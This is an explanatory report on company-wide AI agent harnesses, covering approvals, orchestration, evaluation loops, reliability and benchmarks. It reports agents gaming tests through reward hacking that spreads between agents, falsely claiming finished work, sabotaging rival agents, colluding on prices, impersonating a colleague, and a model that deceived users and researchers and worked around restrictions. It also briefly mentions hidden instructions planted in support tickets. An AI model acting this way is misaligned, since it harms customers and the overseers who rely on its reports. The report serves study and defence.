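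A company AI harness would be third-party software connected to billing, support, engineering and finance. Buying one product instead of 20 would mean fewer suppliers to check, but a breach of that product could expose the whole business.

### What each approval costs

A rough calculation shows where a company might set its limit. Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour and takes two minutes to review a refund, so each review costs $1. If 2% of the refunds the agent proposes are wrong, and the reviewer catches them all, a review saves on average 2% of the refund. Reviewing saves more than it costs for refunds above $50, because 2% of $50 is $1. If better models cut the share of wrong refunds to 0.5%, the limit could rise to $200.

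This assumes that wrong refunds are accidents. An attacker who learns of a $50 limit will repeatedly ask for $49, which is another reason for a daily cap.

Approving every write action could take an employee most of a working day. If the agent handles 200 tickets a day and takes four write actions on each, OpenAI's default setting would produce 800 approval requests. At 30 seconds each, they would take six hours and 40 minutes. If the company required approval only for refunds above $50, and ten came in a day, reviewing them at two minutes each would take 20 minutes. Requiring approval for every action might even be less safe, because a person who has already clicked "approve" 700 times that day has probably stopped reading the requests.

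An approver also needs enough information to judge the request. If the head of support sees only the agent's summary, a hidden instruction that misled the agent may mislead her too. She needs the customer's original message and the billing record, and time to read them.

Current products restrict agents by default. OpenAI launched workspace agents switched off for large organisations, Google blocks unregistered tools, and Amazon's rules deny anything that hasn't been permitted. One click on such a system would install agents that could do very little until someone granted them permissions tool by tool. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a training exercise in which engineers secure a single mortgage agent, takes about 100 minutes. Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said in TechTarget's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform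 adds 'connective tissue' to Vertex AI* that the success of Google's security tools for agents would depend partly on whether enforcing policies is practical or "operationally heavy".

A vendor could reduce the work by offering standard permissions for common jobs, and a chief executive could accept them all with one click. But a standard limit suits some companies much better than others. A $50 limit on refunds made without human approval might be about right for a golf app. The same limit would let the agent make almost every refund alone at a shop that sells $12 phone cases, and would send almost every refund to a person at a firm that sells $12,000 machines.

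## How agents are directed, coordinated and corrected

Permissions determine what each agent may do, but not what it should work on or what happens when two agents with valid permissions work against each other. A company AI harness would also have to turn company-wide goals into tasks for individual agents, keep those tasks from conflicting, and improve agents that perform badly.

### Dividing a goal into tasks

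The usual design puts one agent in charge of the others. This orchestrating agent receives a goal, writes tasks for the other agents and decides what to do with their results. If the goal is to sort out the double charges from a faulty checkout, the work might go like this:

1. The orchestrating agent divides the goal into three tasks. An engineering agent will repair the fault, a finance agent will list everyone who paid twice, and a support agent will write to those customers.
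2. It puts the tasks in order. Engineering and finance can start at once, but the support agent has to wait for the list.
3. Each agent receives its task, the information it needs and a description of the finished result. For finance, that is a table of customers, dates and amounts.
4. The finance agent returns 340 customers who each paid an extra $30, or $10,200 in all. The orchestrating agent compares this with the billing system, which shows $10,500 in duplicate payments, and sends the list back. The finance agent finds ten customers it had missed.
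5. Once the totals match and the repair has passed its tests, the support agent writes to all 350.

The check in the fourth step works because the billing system supplies an independent figure. No independent source exists for checking the wording of the apology, so the orchestrating agent would have to rely on its own judgement or another model's.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently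 found 21. But the group also used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. Within the code that both searched, the two methods cost about the same per flaw.

Searching for security flaws suits this arrangement because an agent that misses one doesn't damage another's work. Building a product is harder. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a computer game. It told some groups simply to cooperate, assigned roles in others, and in the rest named one agent chief executive to give the others their tasks. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. Agents on two older models produced hundreds of conflicting code changes and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes.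 Putting one agent in charge is easy, but how well the agents work together depends much more on the model.

Important facts can also get lost between agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This is good evidence for Wells's practice of giving one model everything, at least where the business is small enough. In a larger business, a support agent might know that every double-charged customer had used the same discount code, but never mention it while the other agents blamed the payment provider.

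### When targets conflict

A marketing agent needs a target that it can affect, and the number of sign-ups is an obvious choice. For example, a company sells a product for $100 to 1,000 customers, each of whom costs $40 to serve. Its marketing agent cuts the price by 30% and gains 200 customers.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $70 |
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
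| Revenue | $100,000 | $84,000 |
| Cost of serving them | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Profit | $60,000 | $36,000 |

Sign-ups have risen by 20%, so the agent has done well on its target, but profit has fallen by 40%. The new customers add $6,000, while the 1,000 existing ones each pay $30 less, which loses $30,000. To keep profit level, the price cut needed to double the number of customers.

A finance agent with a profit target would put the price back up, and the marketing agent might then cut it again. Anthropic has observed similar conflicts between agents. Its researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their software.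 Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

That is a huge improvement, but someone would still have to set the price after a truce between marketing and finance. Some Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute over programming languages with a performance contest. In one such contest, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. Wells expects to avoid corporate politics by owning the businesses he automates, but agents with separate targets could bring some of it back.

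Companies give agents narrower targets than profit because profit, like retention, is hard to trace to any one answer from a support agent. The simplest remedy, judging every agent by the company's profit, can also reward the wrong conduct. Anthropic put between three and eight profit-maximising agents in a pricing game with a private channel, and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Agents that did this for real companies could expose their owners to prosecution for price-fixing.

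A company could instead keep the narrow targets and limit how agents pursue them. The marketing agent might seek as many sign-ups as possible, as long as expected profit does not fall and a person approves any price change. OpenAI says the shared business context in Frontier includes which outcomes matter to the company. That would help agents apply such a rule, but the company still has to choose it, since a start-up trying to outgrow a rival might gladly give up $24,000 for 200 customers.

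### Testing and correcting an agent

Even an agent with the right target will make mistakes. In an evaluation loop, people or software grade an agent's work, and the company uses the grades to change how the agent works. OpenAI (2026) built such a loop into Presence, a product it launched in July for agents that deal with customers or staff requests. Engineers set up Presence for each buyer.

The loop starts before any customer reaches the agent. If a company has a new policy that annual subscribers can get a refund within 30 days, simulated customers might ask for one on day 10 and on day 31, and another might ask for a refund on somebody else's account. Graders then check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and handed the case to a person when it should have. OpenAI also has the company define success criteria and run acceptance tests before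 launch.

After launch, real conversations expose cases the simulations missed. For example, 60 people in a week might ask about subscriptions they bought as gifts, and the agent might hand them all over because its instructions don't mention gifts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) explains that handovers are one of the signals Presence collects. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigates the signals and proposes a change, in this case perhaps an instruction to refund gift subscriptions.

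The company's team tests the proposal against the version already in use. On 200 test conversations, for example, the new version might resolve 30 more gift cases correctly but also refund four gift recipients who hadn't paid for the gift. The team would send the change back. Once a corrected version passes, people approve a gradual release, and they can restore the old version if something goes wrong. OpenAI says every change requires human approval.

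A loop like this depends on someone recognising a bad answer. Staff in OpenAI's support department flag good and bad conversations, which become tests that run continuously on live work (OpenAI, 2025). Software grades the answers for tone, correctness and compliance with policy. OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* describes a similar process, in which experts' corrections become tests for the same error. Further tests check that a fix hasn't broken anything that used to work.

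OpenAI uses Presence on its English-language phone support line. The company reports that the agent met or exceeded its standards for human support staff within weeks. It says the agent now resolves 75% of issues without a person, and that the improvement loop cut handovers by 15 percentage points in ten days.

OpenAI omits several facts that a buyer would need. It doesn't define "resolved" or give the number of calls, the error rate or the cost. If the agent resolves 750 of 1,000 calls but 100 of those callers ring back the next day with the same problem, the true rate is 65%. OpenAI also omits the initial handover rate. A fall from 40% to 25% would remove more than a third of handovers, while a fall from 90% to 75% would remove only a sixth. OpenAI's launch team also worked on the improvements, so another company might not get the same result as quickly.

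The number of handovers can also fall because the agent makes it hard to reach a person and some callers give up. Presence's graders check whether the agent handed over when it should have, but OpenAI has not published those grades for its phone line.

*Google Research Releases Harness² to Improve AI Agents Without Retraining Models* (Smith, 2026) describes free software, released in October, that lets agents improve their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the model stays the same. Smith reports early gains of up to 11.8 points and warns that agents that rewrite their own guardrails need oversight.

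### Running a business by trial and reward

Wells would like to go further and grade agents by the business's own results, as part of his plan to treat a business as a reinforcement learning problem. An agent that introduced a new cancellation page, for example, would receive a reward based on the revenue from customers who stay. According to Y Combinator's profile, he thinks this is becoming practical because he expects the cost of making code and content to fall by a factor of 1,000, which would make extra versions of a page very cheap to produce.

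The difficulty is that customers' behaviour varies a lot by chance. If 25 of 500 customers cancel in one month and 20 in the next, the new page may have helped, or five people may simply have been busy. A common rule for the number of customers needed to tell the difference is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where n is the number in each of two groups, p is the average rate across the groups and d is the difference sought. With that many customers, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

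Suppose a new page cuts monthly cancellations from 5% to 4%. The average rate is 4.5% and the difference is 1 percentage point, so the number of customers needed on each page is n ≈ 16 × 0.045 × 0.955/0.01², or about 6,900. The company needs 13,800 customers across the old and new pages, and must wait a month for the result. A business with 1,000 customers could put only 500 in each group, and could reliably detect only a drop from 5% to less than 2%, which few changes to a web page achieve.

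Lower coding costs let a company build more versions to test but don't give it more customers to test them on, so they don't solve this problem. Testing 20 new pages would require 138,000 customers, plus a comparison group. About one in 20 useless pages would appear to have an effect, and a system that automatically kept the pages that seemed to do better would keep some of these.

Advertising supports Wells's prediction much better. Detecting a rise in the click rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,900 views of each advertisement, which a busy campaign can get in a day. WordSpike reports that Wells estimates a short AI-made video costs a few dollars, compared with $10,000 for a conventional one. Agents could run hundreds of these tests a year and learn a lot about which videos people click on, though a click does not necessarily lead to a profitable customer.

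Wells would pool the lessons from many products, which is a good answer to the shortage of customers. Fourteen products with 1,000 customers each would together have enough customers for the cancellation test. Each product could show the old page to half its customers and the new page to the rest, and Rocketable could combine the results before copying the winner to every product, as Wells plans. According to WordSpike, he looks for products with many low-paying customers, because they produce more data, and for niches where the same workflows apply.

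Pooling works only as far as the products are alike. The new page might cut cancellations from 5% to 2% at seven of the 14 products and raise them from 5% to 6% at the other seven. The average would fall to 4%, and a system that used only the average would install the page at all 14. Finding out which products it harms would require enough customers at each one, and pooling was meant to make up for having too few. Some lessons, such as how to word a payment reminder, will carry over well, but others, such as the best month to offer golfers a discount, probably won't.

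Rocketable's public software does not yet work this way. The version Rocketable (2026) published in July lets agents pass work to subagents and keep working towards a goal, and it includes a tool for running benchmarks. It also checks for unsafe combinations of permission and delegation, which is useful when an agent that can't issue refunds might direct one that can. The company labels the software experimental, and its introductory document describes no way to tune agents on revenue, retention or any other business result.

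### How cheating spreads among agents

A system that learns from rewards can also learn to collect them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A company AI harness could make this worse because its agents would share records and learn from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Harvard Business School researcher Vaid tested that possibility in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

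The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, like a test that expects an adding program to return 5 for 2 + 2. They could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by stopping to report the fault. They cheated if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which their instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which in most cases carried a label of "accepted" or "rejected".

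| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% |

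The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it, and 59 of them went on to cheat. One explanation is that the record gave them a way to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. Agents also copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted".

In new teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no earlier example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents without it. A company that tells its agents exactly how it will score them may see similar cheating.

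Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. In another experiment, after a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

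These rates may not apply to every company's agents. All the tasks were programming problems, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so choosing the model carefully might prevent much of the problem. However, Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Cheating also didn't always carry over to new tasks. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

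Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but one also arose on its own among 100 Google DeepMind agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could change the meaning of a statement's symbols until the statement was trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the system added it to a shared library that other agents used to learn good technique. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

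The same thing could happen in a business whose agents share a score. A support agent might find that it can mark tickets as resolved without helping the customer. If the harness counts these as successes and stores the method in a shared memory, other agents may adopt it, and the company's resolution rate will rise while its service gets worse. Financial rewards are harder to fake, but agents can exploit them too. An agent could cut cancellations from 5% to 4% by hiding the cancel button. With 6,900 customers in each group, the test would correctly show that fewer had left, and Wells's system would hide the button in every product.

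Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to reverse an acceptance. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note in the record that auditors had later overturned the approval. A company could adapt the idea by phoning a random sample of customers whose tickets the agents had closed, or by counting how many wrote in again within a month. It should keep these results out of the agents' scores and instructions, and remove methods that fail from shared memory before other agents find them.

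## How reliably agents do a company's work

Most jobs in a company take many steps, so an agent that rarely fails at any one step can still fail at most of its jobs. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its 20-step jobs. At 95% per step, it completes 36%. To complete 99% of them, it would have to be 99.95% reliable at each step.

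Agentpedia, a website that covers new models, reports that Claude Fable 5 met 92% of the grading criteria on a set of legal tasks from the software company Harvey, but met every criterion on only 17% of the tasks. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion would get that result if each task had about 21 independent criteria. A lawyer who has to find the mistakes in most of the documents saves much less than 92% of the time the work takes.

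### When checks and retries help

The calculation assumes that nobody catches errors and that the agent gets only one attempt at each step. Suppose instead that the harness checks every step and the agent retries a failed step once. If the check catches every error and second attempts succeed as often as first ones, a 95% reliable step goes wrong only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05²). The agent then completes 95% of its 20-step jobs instead of 36%. If the check catches only 80% of errors, the agent completes 79%.

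Code is easier to check reliably than a sales email or a hiring decision, and some steps can't be undone. For example, an agent can correct an apology to 350 customers only before sending it.

Retrying helps less when an agent fails at the same tasks every time. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, describes an agent that ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that were moderately difficult for it, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its success rate on a first attempt would be 50%. A second attempt would raise this to 58%, compared with 75% if each attempt's errors were independent. No number of attempts would raise it above 67%.

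Linked errors can also make an agent more reliable than the formula suggests. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy in one job out of 20 and then gets every step of that job wrong, but makes no errors in the other jobs. It is 95% reliable per step and also completes 95% of its jobs. Measuring how well agents do whole jobs therefore requires testing them on whole jobs.

### Real freelance projects

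Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelance professionals to do, in fields such as product design, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if they find its work at least as good.

The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, more than double the 17.9% of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

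An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects can already save a company money. Suppose a professional charges $200 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and reviewing the result costs $30. A company that tries the agent first, and hires the professional when the agent fails, spends an average of $50 + 0.587 × $200, or about $167 per project. At these prices, trying the agent first saves money if it succeeds on more than 25% of projects, so Fable 5.2 would be worth trying and Fable 5.1 would not. This assumes the reviewer can recognise bad work, since a company that accepts a faulty design may have to pay for the consequences later.

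The index covers many kinds of work but leaves out projects that require the freelancer to talk to the client or work in a team. Each project also comes with a written brief and has a clear end. A manager at a software company often has to find out what the customer wants before anyone can write a brief.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its staff time professionals on a set of tasks, run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results, which can take this form:

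P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which P is 50%. A 27-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months over the period from 2019 covered in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

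The current trend doubles the horizon every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about 3.2 over the six months of Wells's forecast. If the trend continues, November's 27-hour horizon will grow to about 50 hours by the February deadline.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including tasks that only a few people had attempted. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

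Few companies would let an agent do work that it gets wrong half the time. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks:

| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

The last row is only an illustration, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon. An accurate one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. But 16 minutes is still long enough for most support tickets. If β stayed the same, the trend would lengthen every horizon in the table by a factor of 3.2 in six months.

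A longer horizon would help with some of a company's work more than the rest. Answering 1,000 support tickets is a short task done 1,000 times, so a high success rate matters more than a long horizon. A long horizon matters for a job such as moving a product to a new billing system, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

METR's tasks also differ from a company's in ways that make agents look more capable. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they are self-contained, and software can grade them. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project. An employee who has worked on the same product for five years might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes, and an agent without that employee's knowledge might still fail at it.

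Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a chief executive has many more of them in a day than a programmer does.

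Tripling a time horizon can represent a larger or smaller gain in ability, depending on where the horizon starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, which makes their recent progress more impressive.

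### Agents that run a business

The most direct test of Wells's idea is to put an agent in charge of a business. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to staff who argued for them, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking costs mostly stopped the losses, though customers could still talk them into bad deals.

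Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine over many months. Early models sometimes acted as if goods had arrived before they had, and never recovered from the error. In June 2026, Agentpedia listed best final balances of $5,787 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $5,680 for the newer Fable 5, both more than ten times the starting money. But Fable 5 was the stronger model on most other tests, so progress in general ability does not always lead to better business results. A vending machine is also an easy business to run, with no staff and no code to repair.

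TheAgentCompany, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a software firm in which agents attempt 175 tasks and message simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks in December 2024, and a later one completed about 30% in 2025. Those models are now far out of date, but one failure is still instructive. When an agent could not find the colleague it needed to ask, it gave another user that colleague's name and carried on.

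AutomationBench is a better guide to current agents because it tests work that runs across several business systems. Its maker is Zapier, which sells software for linking business apps. Each task sets up a small simulated company with its own records, inboxes and calendars, drawn from 47 apps. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, someone tells the agent that the company has just closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and asks it to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The agent has to:

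1. Pick the right deal from three customers with nearly identical names.
2. Convert €120,000 into dollars at the newer of two exchange rates, which gives $156,000.
3. Notice that a newer entry has moved Meridian from "Mid-Market" to "Enterprise".
4. Find the email that sets out which team hears about which kind of customer.
5. Discover that Meridian's parent company has a critical support case open, so a second team must hear about the deal too.

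Software then checks the records and sent emails rather than relying on the agent's report. One mistake fails the whole task, such as also sending a correct notice to a team that should not have received it.

The best model completed only 9.9% of these tasks in April 2026, according to Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*. By November, Anthropic listed 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Zapier also gives the best score in each business function:

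| Function | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

The fivefold improvement in about seven months suggests Wells was right to expect rapid change. But the best agents still fail at about a third of the marketing tasks and more than half of the support tasks.

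Many of the failures involve a broken rule instead of unfinished work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, *AutomationBench-AA*, which gives credit for partly completed tasks. Gemini 4 Neon achieved 94% of the objectives when rule violations were ignored, but scored 79.3% when they were counted. An agent that sends a salary report to the right manager and also to the whole sales team has achieved its objective, but has left the company worse off than if it had done nothing.

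Shepard and Salimans also describe more ordinary mistakes by the April models. Agents gave up when a first search found nothing, or assumed data would be in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Given a list of 12 emails, they often dealt with only some and summarised the job as if they had done them all. They also paraphrased text they were supposed to copy exactly.

Agents do worse on the benchmark than they would on routine work. The benchmark's designers started from workflows that Zapier's customers had found difficult, then added misleading records and made the easy tasks harder. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. This helps explain why the best model completes only 46% of the benchmark's support tasks, while OpenAI reports that its Presence agent resolves 75% of support calls.

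To confirm that the tasks were solvable, the designers gave models hints that named the apps and functions to use but not the values to enter. Even small models then scored about 80% to 100%. This is encouraging for a company AI harness, because it means that much of the difficulty lies in finding out how a company works, and a good harness could give every agent that information in advance. However, the designers wrote a hint for each task, and a harness would need instructions general enough to cover tasks that nobody had foreseen.

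Combining models could also help. In April, Opus 4.7 completed 9.9% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6%, but 70% of Gemini's successes were on tasks that Opus had failed. Between them they completed about 16.6%, so retrying a failed task with a different model may work better than retrying it with the same one. A company would benefit only if it could tell which of the two had succeeded.

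### When an agent misreports its work

Agents often report success when they have failed. In the April tests on AutomationBench, Opus falsely claimed to have finished the job in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Opus failed at 90.1% of tasks, so it falsely reported success on about 65% of all tasks. Even if it also reported every real success, about 87% of its success reports were false.

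Better models improve these odds, but not enough on their own. If an agent now completes 54% of tasks and still reports success on 72% of the tasks it fails, 38% of its reports of success are false.

This problem led OpenAI to announce on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on evaluations of both behaviours (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

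OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). It also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than its predecessor. A company wants an agent that keeps looking when the first search for an invoice finds nothing. But if the invoice is in a folder the agent doesn't have permission to open, the same persistence may lead it to look for a way around the restriction. Training an agent to finish more tasks may also teach it to claim it has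 finished a task when it hasn't.

Truthful reporting matters because a manager who delegates work usually sees only the report. Suppose one agent completes 54 of 100 jobs and correctly identifies the 46 it failed, while another completes 70 but reports success on all 100. Staff can go straight to the first agent's 46 failures. They would have to check all 100 of the second agent's jobs to find its 30 failures, or wait for customers to complain. The first agent would be more useful to many companies, even though it completes fewer jobs.

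False reports also keep the remedies for compounding errors from working. A harness retries a step only if it detects that the step has failed, and if an agent falsely reports that the customer list is complete, the orchestrating agent will tell the support agent to start writing. A false success can also spread to other agents, as accepted cheats did in Vaid's experiments.

A company can protect itself by checking its own records rather than relying on the agent's account of them, as AutomationBench does. But it has no such record when an agent reports that it read all 40 customer interviews and found no complaints about price, so someone would have to read at least some of the interviews to check the claim.

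OpenAI launched Dots, an agent for office work, the day after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and said that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra instead. Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, tried it on his own business. He estimated that it did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his time, including a draft email to a lawyer about vacation policy and an insurance form that required details from the lease and the budget. That saves a lot of time for a small company, but the savings would shrink quickly if he had to check every answer against the lease.

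### Functions with and without evidence

The evidence is strongest for software engineering. Besides METR's work, it includes FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether the maintainers of real open-source projects would accept an agent's changes. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, according to Anthropic. An agent at that level can do a large share of a small company's programming if someone competent reviews its work.

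AutomationBench covers the routine administration of marketing, operations, finance, sales, support and human resources, and the Remote Labor Index covers many kinds of design and media work. But these tests cover only part of each function. An agent that records deals correctly and emails the right job applicants may still be unable to win a deal or choose whom to hire. AutomationBench also gives each agent one instruction and no chance to ask a question, while much support and sales work is conversation.

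Integration across functions has the best evidence of the four things Wells wanted from a company run by agents. The closest tests of resource allocation are a shop and a simulated vending machine, where a bad decision wastes a few hundred dollars of stock. None of these tests covers a decision to discontinue a product, a year of negotiations with a difficult supplier or the dismissal of an employee.

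They also don't show how all the functions would perform together for a year, with real customers and with attackers who hide instructions in support tickets. Skyfall AI's three businesses come closer to that test, though their revenue figures are hard to interpret. If a vendor sells a one-click harness without first running such a test, its first customers will be testing it themselves.

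## What it takes to install agents in a business

In a benchmark such as AutomationBench, the testers connect the agent to every app it needs before it starts. A company has to make those connections itself, decide what the agent may do with them and get its lawyers to approve the plan. OpenAI has published the steps for installing Presence, the product behind its phone support line, and people take part in every step.

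### One job at a time

Suppose a company that sells software subscriptions wants an agent to deal with billing complaints. OpenAI sends forward deployed engineers, a vendor's engineers who work inside a customer's organisation to put a system into use. A partner firm may send engineers too, or do the work instead. The installation goes roughly like this:

1. The customer's managers and the engineers choose one job and define success. They might start with double charges, and aim to resolve 70% of cases without a person while making fewer than one wrong refund in 200.
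2. The engineers connect the agent to the knowledge and systems the job requires, here the refund policy, the billing system and the ticketing tool. The agent gets no access to anything else.
3. The company decides what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and when a person should take over. The engineers turn these decisions into permissions and rules.
4. Specialists in security, privacy and law review the plan, including which data the agent can see and how long the logs keep them.
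5. The engineers and the customer's team test the agent on simulated conversations, and the customer decides whether to accept it.
6. They launch it gradually, perhaps on 5% of complaints at first, and watch the results.
7. They correct what goes wrong, then widen the agent's work or start on another job.

Setting up an agent for a second job should go faster, because OpenAI lets a company reuse its policies, tests and handover rules. But an agent that screens job applicants would need different connections from one that refunds double charges, and would raise different legal questions. A company that wanted agents in every department would have to repeat much of this work for each one.

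OpenAI warns that an agent does not become ready for live use "simply by ingesting documents". When it launched Presence in July 2026, customers could not install the product themselves. They had to apply through OpenAI's sales staff, and access depended on whether the job was suitable, the customer was ready and enough engineers were free. Three large companies named at the launch, including the bank BBVA, were still exploring or testing the product. The only live example OpenAI described was its own phone line.

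### Time and cost

OpenAI sets the price and scope of Presence separately for each customer and has not published a typical price or duration. OpenAI's own phone agent was up to standard within weeks, but the engineers already knew the systems and did not have to satisfy another company's lawyers.

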